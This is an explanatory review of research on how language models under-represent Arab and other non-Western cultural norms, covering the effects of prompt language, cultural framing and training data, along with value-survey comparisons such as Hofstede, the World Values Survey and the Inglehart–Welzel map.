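# Under-representation of Arab and other non-Western norms in English-prompted and monolingual language models

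## What does it mean for a language model to under-represent a culture's norms?

A language model under-represents a culture's norms when its answers better fit another population's habits, values or expectations, in a setting where that culture's own are the natural guide. Researchers have mostly documented a tilt toward Western, and often American, answers. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) illustrated this with Arabic sentences that two chat models had to finish, OpenAI's GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, a model built mainly for Arabic. One sentence began, in translation, "After Maghrib prayer I'm going with friends to drink", referring to the Muslim prayer at sunset. Between them, the models suggested wine, whisky, tequila, hibiscus, coffee and mocha. Going for a drink usually means alcohol in English, but Naous and colleagues point out that in the mostly Muslim Arab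 world it usually means coffee or tea. The mention of prayer makes the alcoholic reading stranger still.

Half of those suggestions were sensible. For another prompt from Naous and colleagues, about the dinners an Arab grandmother always makes, the models suggested ravioli and steak as well as kabsa and maqluba, two Arab rice dishes. So the models could produce Arab food and drink, but they also suggested Western items where those did not belong. Under-representation in this sense is about how often a model suggests Arab items, or how high it ranks them, and measuring it requires counting results across hundreds of sentences, not just looking at a few hand-picked completions.

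### How a language model learns, and from what

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step produces a sentence. During training, a program runs through an enormous text collection, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give that token a higher probability in future. An older family of models, of which Google's BERT is the best known, is trained to fill in blanks in sentences, but the principle is the same. The probabilities depend on how similar passages continued in the training text, and nothing in the procedure marks a continuation as polite, pious or true.

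The mix of languages in the training text can therefore matter. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, cite a figure of 96% English for the training text of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with the same underlying language model as the first ChatGPT. A model of this kind uses one set of internal numbers for all its languages, so an association picked up from English text can appear in an Arabic sentence. Language is only a rough guide to content, though, since an Arabic web page may be about Hollywood. For this reason, Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, look for the source of the Western tilt both in what the training text covers and in features of the languages themselves.

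Initial training on the text produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Developers then post-train the model by giving it example answers to imitate. They often also have people compare several responses, then train the model to make the preferred kind more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training can also introduce a cultural slant, because someone decides what a good answer looks like.

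There is some evidence that instruction tuning (post-training on examples of how to follow requests) makes models more likely to give American answers. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" in eleven languages other than English, without naming a country. In every model family they compared, the instruction-tuned version gave the American answer more often than the base version did. Part of the increase occurred because the tuned models offered more alternative answers per question, and the American one tended to be among them. Arabic was not one of the eleven languages.

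### Languages, framings and defaults

A *monolingual model*, such as AraBERT, is trained on text in only one language, in this case Arabic. A *multilingual model*, such as GPT-4, is trained on text in several. Jais, the model family behind JAIS-Chat, is an *Arabic-centred model* but not a monolingual one. Its developers trained it on Arabic and English together and used more English than Arabic examples to tune the chat version. JAIS-Chat's mention of tequila is therefore not evidence about the effects of Arabic-only training.

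The *prompt language* is the language of the question or instruction given to the model. *Cultural framing* means naming a country or culture in the prompt, as in "for an average Egyptian". The model's *default answer* is its reply to a prompt that names no country, culture or person.

Prompt language and cultural framing can vary independently, so it helps to check which of them a study changed. Cao and colleagues changed only the prompt language. They asked ChatGPT in English what holds "for an average Chinese", then asked again in Chinese with the same phrase translated. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, varied both. They wrote each question in English and in a second language, with and without an opening line such as "I live in Turkey", which gave four versions. If a researcher switched from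 an English question with no cultural framing to an Arabic one about "an average Egyptian", nobody could tell which change had affected the answer.

### Stated values, knowledge and unprompted use

Studies of culture in language models often do not distinguish between the values a model expresses by default, whether it can correctly answer direct questions about a culture, and whether it uses that knowledge without being told to.

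A model's stated values are the opinions and preferences it gives when a prompt doesn't specify a culture. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes an experiment that tested these values in two models, OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, which is made by the Chinese company Baidu. When prompted in English, the models gave answers with an independent social orientation, meaning roughly that the answers treated people primarily as separate individuals rather than as members of a group. The researchers associate this outlook with the United States.

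A model's knowledge of a norm can be tested with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a green hat is a suitable gift for a man in China. The correct answer is no, because a green hat there implies that the wearer's wife is unfaithful. For *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote thousands of such questions about taboos in 77 countries and territories. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 76% of the English ones right.

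A model can encode a fact about a culture but not use it unless the prompt mentions that culture, even when the prompt is in the culture's language. Japanese pumpkins are mostly green, but when Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. They call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap.

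The gap between recognising a taboo and avoiding it can be wide. He and colleagues also hid their taboos in harmless-looking requests that never mentioned a prohibition. For 68% of the taboos, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo when asked directly in English but still gave an offending reply to the disguised request. It both recognised and avoided the taboo in only 27% of cases. GPT-4o drafted the requests as traps and the researchers checked them, so 68% should not be read as a failure rate for ordinary conversation. The result does show that a high score on a quiz about customs is weak evidence that a model will respect them.

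In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found the same separation with everyday etiquette. They wrote 9,261 short situations covering 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the fitting advice is to set it aside and open it later. They gave the situations, with the country named, to three open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download). When choosing between two options, the models picked the documented behaviour 75.6% to 87.3% of the time. When writing advice freely, they produced it in only 58.2% to 74.5% of cases. Guessing accounts for some of the difference, since choosing at random between two options scores 50%, while free writing has no such floor. *Saudi-Alignment Benchmark* (2025), a test of norms and local knowledge in Saudi Arabia, also found that models generally did better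 at selecting an answer than at generating one.

When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' free-form advice in the etiquette study matched the local norm only 40% to 52% of the time. It matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. Arif and colleagues then compared the models' internal states with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed those states the least of all 75 countries, so a model given no country was, in effect, already answering for an American setting.

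How to fix a bad result depends on these distinctions. If a model lacks a fact, training it on more text about the culture may supply it. If the model has the fact but doesn't use it, a few words of context in the prompt may be enough, as they were in the pumpkin example. Neither remedy determines which values a model should state when nobody has mentioned a culture.

### What "norm" refers to

Researchers measure these things with several kinds of test, and "norm" changes its meaning from one to the next.

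*Value surveys* are questionnaires written for people that researchers give to a model. The Values Survey Module (VSM 2013) has 24 items and yields scores on six dimensions of national culture defined by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, including individualism and power distance (roughly, the acceptance of unequal power). On one item, respondents rate the importance of having enough time for personal or home life on a five-point scale. For the World Values Survey (WVS), interviewers ask samples of adults in dozens of countries about their beliefs and values. In both surveys, a country's norm is a summary of its respondents' answers. That summary can hide much disagreement, and any given Egyptian may not hold the average Egyptian view.

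The same questionnaire can also measure different things depending on its wording. Hofstede's items address the respondent as "you". Cao and colleagues rewrote them to ask about an average member of each nation, because they did not want to attribute an identity to ChatGPT. The model's answers therefore describe Chinese or German people, and are closer to a measure of its knowledge of them than of its default values.

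*Fill-in-the-blank sentences* let researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to different ways of filling the same gap. For the Arab grandmother's dinner, Naous and colleagues compare majboos, a Gulf rice dish, with lasagna. They make such comparisons on a large scale with CAMeL, their collection of Arabic prompts and culturally marked names, dishes and places. The norm here is a judgement about which words fit an Arab setting, and it doesn't involve anyone's moral opinions.

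*Locally written questions* come from people who live in the place concerned. For *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) recruited twelve annotators from Java and Bali to write questions in Indonesian and in Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers. They did not simply translate an English test because many of its questions are about snow or winter sports, or use American names and places, and none of that is common sense in Indonesia. The norm here is everyday knowledge that local people take for granted.

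Tests of etiquette, such as the birthday present and the green hat, draw on published guides to customs. In these tests, a norm is whatever a guide describes as expected or forbidden, and guides can be wrong. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, gathered descriptions of behaviour in Arab countries from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing database. Annotators, nearly all living in the countries concerned, rejected about 15% of the candidate items.

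### Coarse groupings

The studies use the categories "Western", "Arab" and "non-Western", which are crude. Naous and colleagues use "Western" to mean Western Europe and North America, and acknowledge that many of their dishes and places could be sorted more finely by region or country. Other researchers prefer WEIRD, short for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, a label for the societies most studied in psychology. "Non-Western" groups Indonesia, Japan and Saudi Arabia together only because none of them is Western.

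"Arab" covers more than 400 million people in 22 countries. The norms that Liang and colleagues collected on alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya, to drinking in licensed or restricted venues in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, to a fairly liberal attitude in Lebanon. Holding hands in public is acceptable in Lebanon and in Tunisian cities, but the advice for Egypt and Syria is to avoid it. A model with no Western defaults could still apply Saudi norms to a Lebanese user. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) calls for models that suit people from different regions of the Arab world. In the sentence about the sunset prayer, wine is an odd suggestion far more because of the prayer than because of the Arabic language.

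It is also unclear what a model should answer when the context is neutral. Naous and colleagues think this depends on the user. For example, Arabic speakers abroad might want a model to follow the culture of the country where they live. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which compares models with the WVS and the Arab Opinion Index, explicitly takes no position on whether models should reproduce survey answers. Calling a measured difference between a model and a population a fault requires a further argument, which is easy to make for the prayer sentence and much harder for an opinion question that doesn't mention a country.

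### Two claims to test

The common claim that English prompts suppress non-Western norms goes back in large part to Cao and colleagues, who concluded that English prompts were "flattening out cultural differences and biasing them towards American culture". They tested one chatbot on 24 questions for the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Spain. No Arab country was included, and only China and Japan were non-Western.

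The other claim concerns monolingual models, and people make it in opposite directions. Some say a model trained only on Arabic avoids the problem because it never absorbed the English-speaking world's habits. Others say training on one language makes the problem worse because the model has less of the world to draw on. The headline of a Georgia Tech news item about the prayer study, *LLMs Generate Western Bias Even When Trained with Non-Western Languages* (2024), challenges the first view. "Monolingual" can mean English-only as well as Arabic-only, and a result for AraBERT can't be assumed to hold for a model trained only on English.

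## Do English prompts pull answers toward American values?

The claim that English prompts pull ChatGPT's answers toward American values comes from a short workshop paper that Cao and colleagues released in March 2023. Their results are decent evidence that ChatGPT described China differently in English and in Chinese, but much weaker evidence that English made its answers more uniform or more American. The study covered five countries, none of them Arab.

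### What Cao and colleagues asked

They put the 24 questions of the VSM 2013 to ChatGPT in three ways. One English version began "For an average Chinese" (or American, German and so on), and another began "In the Chinese culture setting". The third was a translation of the average-person version into the country's main language (English for the United States). They repeated each question until ChatGPT picked one of the five options, and averaged the scores when it gave more than one.

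Cao and colleagues had to use some judgement to convert ChatGPT's prose into numbers. Its answer on how much Americans want their boss to consult them ranged from "very important" to "of moderate importance", which they scored as 2.5. When it wrote that doing a service to a friend "could be of utmost or very high importance" for some Americans, they scored the answer as 1.0.

The prompts also differed from the survey that people fill in. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), respondents imagine an ideal job and rate how much they would want various things from it. Cao and colleagues left out the ideal job and replaced "you" with an average member of the nation.

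### From answers to scores

The 24 answers yield scores on Hofstede's six dimensions:

- Power distance is the acceptance of unequal power.
- Individualism is the priority of personal over group interests.
- Masculinity is Hofstede's name for valuing achievement and assertiveness over modesty and care.
- Uncertainty avoidance is discomfort with ambiguous situations.
- Long-term orientation is a preference for thrift and effort that pay off later.
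- Indulgence is the free enjoyment of life, as opposed to restraint.

Each score combines four questions. For power distance the formula is

PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

where m07 is the mean answer to question 7, and so on. Questions 7 and 2 ask how important it is that your boss consults you and that you can respect your boss, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). Question 20 asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Question 23 asks whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

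Suppose a country's mean answers are 2.4 for question 7, 1.8 for question 2, 3.1 for question 20 and 2.7 for question 23. The difference between questions 7 and 2 is 0.6, which is multiplied by 35 to give 21 points. The difference between questions 20 and 23 is 0.4, which is multiplied by 25 to give 10. The country's power distance score is 31 plus C, a constant that researchers choose to move scores into a convenient range. Cao and colleagues set it to zero. C cancels out when researchers compare countries on one dimension, which is the use that Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* prescribes, but it can change the order of one country's six scores.

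The multipliers also magnify small changes. If ChatGPT's answer to question 7 moves by half a point, the power distance score moves by 17.5 points. In a human survey, each mean summarises many respondents, so one person changing their answer hardly matters, but Cao and colleagues had one answer per question, or the average of a few.

### How well did ChatGPT's scores match real ones?

To compare ChatGPT's scores with those of real populations, Cao and colleagues used Spearman's correlation coefficient, which measures how similar two rankings are. They ranked the six dimensions by ChatGPT's scores for a country, and again by Hofstede's scores from people in that country. If d is the difference between a dimension's two ranks and n is the number of dimensions, the coefficient (when there are no ties) is

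ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation coefficient is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if the rankings were unrelated. With only six dimensions, the coefficient must exceed 0.8 for p to fall below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

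These are the coefficients that Cao and colleagues reported, with p-values in brackets:

| Culture | English, "for an average…" | English, "in the … culture setting" | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 (0.12) | 0.41 (0.42) | – |
| China | −0.77 (0.07) | 0.32 (0.54) | 0.54 (0.27) |
| Germany | −0.66 (0.16) | −0.14 (0.79) | 0.20 (0.70) |
| Japan | −0.06 (0.91) | 0.12 (0.82) | 0.14 (0.79) |
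| Spain | 0.26 (0.62) | −0.06 (0.91) | 0.32 (0.54) |

The United States has the highest coefficient, and each other country's coefficient is higher in its own language than in the average-person English version. Cao and colleagues based their conclusions on this pattern, but none of the fourteen coefficients is statistically significant.

The published scores also contain two errors, found by applying the formulas to the raw answers in the paper's appendix. The labels on the masculinity and uncertainty avoidance rows are swapped, and China's individualism score for the Chinese prompts should be −52.5, not −17.5.

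Hofstede's scores for the United States are 40 for power distance, 91 for individualism, 62 for masculinity, 46 for uncertainty avoidance, 26 for long-term orientation and 68 for indulgence. ChatGPT's scores have a correlation of 0.70 with these using the labels as published, but 0.84 with the labels corrected (p-value about 0.04). ChatGPT's match with America was therefore closer than Cao and colleagues reported.

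The same corrections have mixed effects elsewhere. China's coefficient becomes −0.71 in English (average-person version) and 0.89 in Chinese, and Germany's becomes −0.43 in English and 0.35 in German. Japan's is slightly worse in Japanese (−0.09) than in English (0.14). Spain's is strongly negative in both English (−0.89) and Spanish (−0.70). All of these figures still depend on setting the constants to zero, so even 0.89 is not firm evidence that ChatGPT described China accurately.

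### Rewording the English also changed the answers

With the slips corrected, Cao and colleagues' other English version, which uses the culture-setting wording, gives China a coefficient of 0.17. More than half of China's gain from −0.71 to 0.89 therefore appeared with the prompt still in English, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gain to language.

Cao and colleagues' consistency check points the same way. They counted how often ChatGPT gave a question the same score under two versions of the prompt. The two English versions agreed on 79% of questions for the United States, 58% for China and 71% for each of the other three countries. The average-person version agreed with its translation on 79% of questions for China, 75% for Germany, 58% for Spain and 42% for Japan. Translating the question therefore changed more answers than rewording it in English for Japan and Spain, but fewer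 for China and Germany.

These percentages also overstate exact agreement, since they match the raw answers only if a half-point difference counts as agreement. For China, ChatGPT gave exactly the same score in English and Chinese on 7 of the 24 questions, or 29%.

ChatGPT also changed its answers easily when challenged. It first rated the importance of interesting work to an average Chinese person as 1.5, on a scale where 1 means "of utmost importance" and 2 means "very important". When Cao and colleagues told it that this was wrong and that Chinese people cared more about other things, it moved to 2.5. When they mentioned a Chinese friend who thought interesting work hardly mattered, it moved to 3.5. When they then insisted that everyone in China considered it of utmost importance, it answered 1.0. Because the answers shift so easily, a single one is a poor measure of what the model would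 usually say about a country.

### Did English reduce the variance?

Cao and colleagues wrote that English prompts "reduce the variance in model responses". If so, ChatGPT's scores for China, Germany, Japan and Spain should be closer together in English than in the four local languages. The table below shows the gap between the highest and lowest of their published scores for the four countries on each dimension, with the two swapped labels corrected. The scores are the same in the March and workshop versions of the paper.

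| Dimension | English, "for an average…" | English, "in the … culture setting" | Local languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Individualism | 52.5 | 87.5 | 52.5 |
| Masculinity | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 72.5 | 67.5 | 90 |
| Long-term orientation | 52.5 | 132.5 | 40 |
| Indulgence | 90 | 120 | 95 |
| Average | 69.6 | 92.9 | 71.3 |

On three of the six dimensions, the gap between countries is the same in average-person English as in the local languages. Correcting China's individualism score widens the local-language individualism gap to 87.5 and raises the average local-language gap to 77.1. After this correction, the average gap is somewhat narrower in average-person English than in the local languages, but it is widest in the culture-setting English version. If English itself reduced the differences between countries, both English versions should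 have shown narrower gaps than the local languages.

The gap between the highest and lowest of four numbers is a crude measure, but the raw answers give much the same result. On a typical question, the highest and lowest countries were 1.0 points apart on the five-point scale in average-person English, 1.2 in the local languages and 1.3 in culture-setting English.

### Did English make the answers more American?

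The other four countries' answers could move toward American answers without moving closer to one another, so a pull toward America has to be measured separately from variance. In the raw data, ChatGPT's answers for these countries under average-person English prompts differed from its answers for Americans by an average of 0.54 points per question. Its answers in the local languages differed from the same American answers by 0.59 points. The English answers therefore lean slightly toward the American ones, which is the direction Cao and colleagues described.

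English prompts do not consistently pull answers toward American values. The answers for China, Germany and Japan were closer to the American ones in English, but those for Spain were closer in Spanish, with a difference of 0.42 points compared with 0.69 in English. With the culture-setting wording, the average difference from the American answers was 0.58, almost the same as in the local languages.

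Cao and colleagues illustrated their claim with two questions. They asked how important it is to an average Japanese person to have enough time for personal or home life. In English, ChatGPT answered that it was of utmost importance, scored 1.0, and cited "work-life balance" and *ikigai*, a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In Japanese, it said that time with family often comes before time for oneself, and chose moderate importance, scored 3.0. (The appendix gives 2.5 for the same question.)

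This difference is large, but it isn't a shift toward the American answer. ChatGPT's answer for an average American was 2.0. Its English answer about Japan is a full point away from that, and its Japanese answer is no further away, or closer if the appendix is right. The scores don't show that the English answer is more American, though its talk of work-life balance may make it sound that way.

The other illustration fits the claim better. When asked in English how much an average Chinese person values interesting work, ChatGPT answered 1.0, the same as for Americans. In Chinese it answered 3.0, and said that challenge, self-improvement and contributing to family and society mattered more. Two hand-picked questions out of 24 can show that the language of a question sometimes changes the answer a lot, but not in which direction it usually shifts answers.

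### Larger tests in 2023

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested three things, one of which was the language of the prompt. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the answers that people in many countries had given. Of these questions, 2,203 came from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers then put the questions to one of Anthropic's own models.

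Their method avoids some of the problems with single answers. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each option and compared it with the percentage of people in a country who chose that option. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of percentages are identical and largest when they have no option in common. They then averaged over the questions to get one similarity score per country.

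In the first experiment, Durmus and colleagues asked the questions in English without naming a country. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. English prompts could explain this pattern, but so could a tendency to give similar answers in any language.

To separate the two, they asked the same questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model translated the questions, and native speakers on the research team checked the translations. If prompting in English had kept the model from expressing Russian views, its answers in Russian should have moved toward those of Russians. They remained closer to the opinions of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. Its answers in Chinese and Turkish did not come to resemble those of people in China or Turkey either.

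For the remaining experiment, they went back to English and asked the model how someone from each of six countries would respond. Its answers became most similar to those of the country named. The model could therefore give answers closer to Russian or Chinese opinion in English, but it needed to be told whose opinion the question was about.

One question was whether people should be free to make public statements calling for violent protest. When asked in Turkish, the model said they should, and defended free expression as a basic human right. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it said the government should be able to prevent such statements, which is what 57% of respondents in Turkey had said.

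Naming a country could also produce a caricature. Around 31% of both Russians and Americans told interviewers that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. By default, the model gave that option a probability of 0.8% and mostly chose "depends on the situation". When the prompt asked it to answer as a Russian would, the probability rose to 73.9%, and its generated explanation was that Russians hold conservative views and follow Orthodox Christian morality. On this question, its default answer differed greatly from typical American opinion, and its Russian answer was more uniform than real Russian opinion.

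The model's default answer also differed from American opinion on a question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of Russians chose it. "Closest to the United States" describes an average over many questions, and on any one of them the model may give an answer that few people in any country share.

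Durmus and colleagues suspected that the model's tilt toward American values came from its training. Most of its training text was in English, and the people who rated its responses were mainly North Americans. Its developers had also trained it on a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but these had not removed the tilt. The experiments don't isolate any of these causes, and they cover only one model from 2023, so they provide limited evidence about others. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that asking in English causes the tilt.

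*Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people who write to a model in other languages get answers that belong to English-speaking culture. Its test covers concrete things, such as holidays and songs, as well as values and opinions. All the OpenAI models tested had the problem. It was worst in GPT-4, the most capable of them, and mildest in the older text-davinci-003. This suggests that making models more capable won't fix the problem by itself.

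Switching languages can't fully solve the problem, since it appeared when the prompts were not in English. Wang and colleagues reduced it by training on more diverse text and by writing prompts that drew attention to culture. Like Durmus and colleagues, they attributed the problem to the dominance of English in the training data. This differs from Cao and colleagues' claim about prompts, because a model trained mostly on English text might give Western answers in every language.

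### What the claim can rest on

The strongest evidence that prompt language affects answers comes from comparisons of English and Chinese. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) gave the VSM 2013 to six open-weight chat models in both languages and found that the models expressed notably different values in each. Each model answered as 54 personas, who came from nine countries, were male or female, and were aged 25, 35 or 45. Every question was put to each persona ten times, which produced 12,960 answers per model in each language, compared with a handful per country in Cao and colleagues' study.

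Zhong and colleagues also found that the personas from different countries differed much less than real people from those countries do. They do not tie this to English, though it resembles the flattening that Cao and colleagues described. These models seem to be generally weak at playing people from different places. The method also calls for caution, because shuffling the order of the answer options in English shifted the scores of one of the six models, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, by about as much as real nations differ from one another.

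The experiment with GPT and ERNIE that MIT Sloan described is the closest thing to evidence of a pull toward American habits of mind. Besides social orientation, the researchers, Zhang and Lu, measured cognitive style, the tendency to treat things in isolation or in context. PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* reports that English prompts drew more answers based on the assumption that current conditions would persist, which psychologists regard as a mark of analytic thinking, while Chinese prompts drew more answers that depended on the situation. Zhang and Lu called the effects "medium to large". One of the two models is Chinese, so the shift is unlikely to be peculiar to models from American developers.

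This evidence supports the claim that a model can express different values in English and in Chinese, and that its English answers can be closer to attitudes associated with the United States. To show that English suppresses a culture's norms, one would also have to show that the model expresses those norms when people ask in the local language. Durmus and colleagues looked for this in Russian, Chinese and Turkish and did not find it. *LLMs and Cultural Values*, a later study of ten models in eleven languages, varies prompt language and cultural framing separately, which is the comparison needed to test the claim. Neither Cao and colleagues' prompts nor Durmus and colleagues' translations provide evidence either way for Arabic.

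## Which populations do model answers resemble, and how well do models describe the others?

When a prompt names no country, OpenAI's GPT models answer value surveys much like people in rich Western countries. The closest country varies with the model and the questions, and often isn't the United States. Naming a country usually moves the answers closer to those of people there, but the models still describe many non-Western populations inaccurately, and some of their errors look like stereotypes.

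### GPT as an extra country in the World Values Survey

Cao and colleagues compared ChatGPT with five countries, too few to show whose answers it most resembles. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, instead treated GPT as one more country in the World Values Survey. They used the answers of 94,278 adults in 65 nations from the survey's seventh wave (2017 to 2022), which were collected mostly in face-to-face interviews. They asked GPT the same questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each, to roughly match the size of a country's sample. After they cleaned the data, 262 variables remained.

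A thousand answers from one model show how much its output varies by chance. There is no particular reason to expect that variation to match the disagreement within a population, so the comparisons below rely mainly on averages.

Atari and colleagues put all the variables on a common scale and measured the distance between every pair of nations, counting GPT as a nation. GPT was nearest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a group consisting of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

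In the main analysis, the researchers first calculated the correlation between GPT's average answers and each nation's average answers across all the variables. This correlation is high if GPT scores high on the same questions as people in that nation, and low on the same questions. They then compared these correlations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. GPT's answers tended to correlate less with those of nations culturally farther from the United States (r = −0.70). Here r is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which has the same range as Spearman's but uses values instead of ranks.

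The more a nation differs culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resemble those of its people. Squaring r gives 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance between nations. A rank correlation gave a similar coefficient, −0.72, and the relationship held after accounting for similarities between neighbouring countries.

Development predicted the resemblance even more strongly. The resemblance had a correlation of 0.85 with both the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, and the logarithm of economic output per person. Its correlation with the share of people who use the internet was 0.69. Since rich countries tend to be culturally closer to the United States, these figures can't show whether GPT's answers are distinctively American or typical of rich, well-connected societies.

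Even the countries most similar to GPT did not necessarily resemble it closely. Atari and colleagues also ran a principal components analysis, which condenses many variables into a few composite scales, ordered by how much of the variation each captures. GPT again fell close to Western countries on the first two scales, which together captured 34.3% of the variation, but it was an outlier among all the nations on the third and fourth. Some of its answers therefore formed a pattern that no surveyed population shares. Durmus and colleagues' model showed a similar mismatch when it gave almost no weight to opinions that large minorities of Americans hold.

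Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that the team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions translated into Spanish, and that the results were largely unchanged. He gave no figures. Spanish is a fairly easy test, because Uruguay was already one of the two nations nearest to GPT on the original questions. A model that gave the same answers in Spanish could still be close to a Spanish-speaking population, whereas a model that gave the same answers in Arabic would not be close to Jordan's population.

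### Thinking style and self-description

Opinions might be easy to copy from text, so Atari and colleagues also tried two tasks that psychologists use to study how people think. In the triad task, people see three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and say which two are most closely related. Psychologists call it analytic thinking to pair hair with beard because they belong to the same abstract category, and holistic thinking to pair hair with shampoo because they are used together. People in WEIRD societies choose the abstract pairing more often than people elsewhere.

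Atari and colleagues queried GPT 1,100 times with 20 such triads and compared its answers with those of 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Almost all the human answers came from volunteers on the website yourmorals.org, so they may not be typical of each country. However, these volunteers probably differ less from WEIRD populations than the wider public does.

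In the other task, people complete the phrase "I am…". WEIRD people tend to give personal traits, as in "I am athletic", while people in other societies more often mention family ties and social roles. Because GPT has no family of its own, Atari and colleagues instead asked it to list ten ways in which "an average person may choose to identify themselves". Its lists emphasised personal characteristics, as a WEIRD person's would.

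This tests how GPT describes people in general, and most people are not WEIRD. The wording may have contributed to the result, since choosing how to identify oneself is a rather individualistic idea. Asking about an average person in Kenya or Morocco would have helped to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a Western default.

### Positions on a cultural map

A simpler comparison uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which two political scientists built from ten survey questions. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two indexes, one of priorities for society and one of priorities for children. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. The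 vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five GPT models on this map alongside 107 countries and territories. They told each model, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". They also tried nine other wordings, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could test the other wordings. A later revision extended the study to models released up to May 2024.

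They measured the distance between a model and a country as the straight line between their points,

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

where x and y are the positions on the two axes. The table shows the two nearest and two farthest countries for the four newer models.

| Model | Nearest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19), Moldova (4.17) |
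| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) |

Jordan was the farthest country from all four models on Tao and colleagues' map. Egypt, Kuwait and Qatar might have been far away too, but the researchers had to leave them out because each had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions. The best-known version of this result therefore omits Egypt, the most populous Arab country.

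These models' answers were closer to those of Scandinavians, the Dutch or Australians than to those of Americans, so "Western" describes their defaults better than "American" does. Similarly, McIntyre (2026) reports in *The world’s leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* that Transformer Lab, a Toronto AI company, found leading models closer to Canadian than to American public opinion on a range of social and political questions.

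All five GPT models leaned toward self-expression values but varied more on the other axis, with no trend from older to newer models. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean could come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of OpenAI's American staff. Their experiment can't distinguish between these causes. Self-expression values include support for gender equality and tolerance of sexual minorities, so moving a model toward a national average on this axis could conflict with human rights standards.

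A model can be close to a country on the map and still differ from it on individual questions. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in answers to the ten questions, and errors on different questions can cancel out. Tao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, which makes the results repeatable but leaves out how divided a country's people are.

### Naming a country

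Tao and colleagues then repeated the test with cultural framing. They told the model that it had been born in a particular country or territory and lived there, then asked the same questions, still in English. They argue that this is more practical than changing the prompt language, because many countries with different values share a language such as Arabic or Spanish, and because many people have to write in English for work but don't want to sound American.

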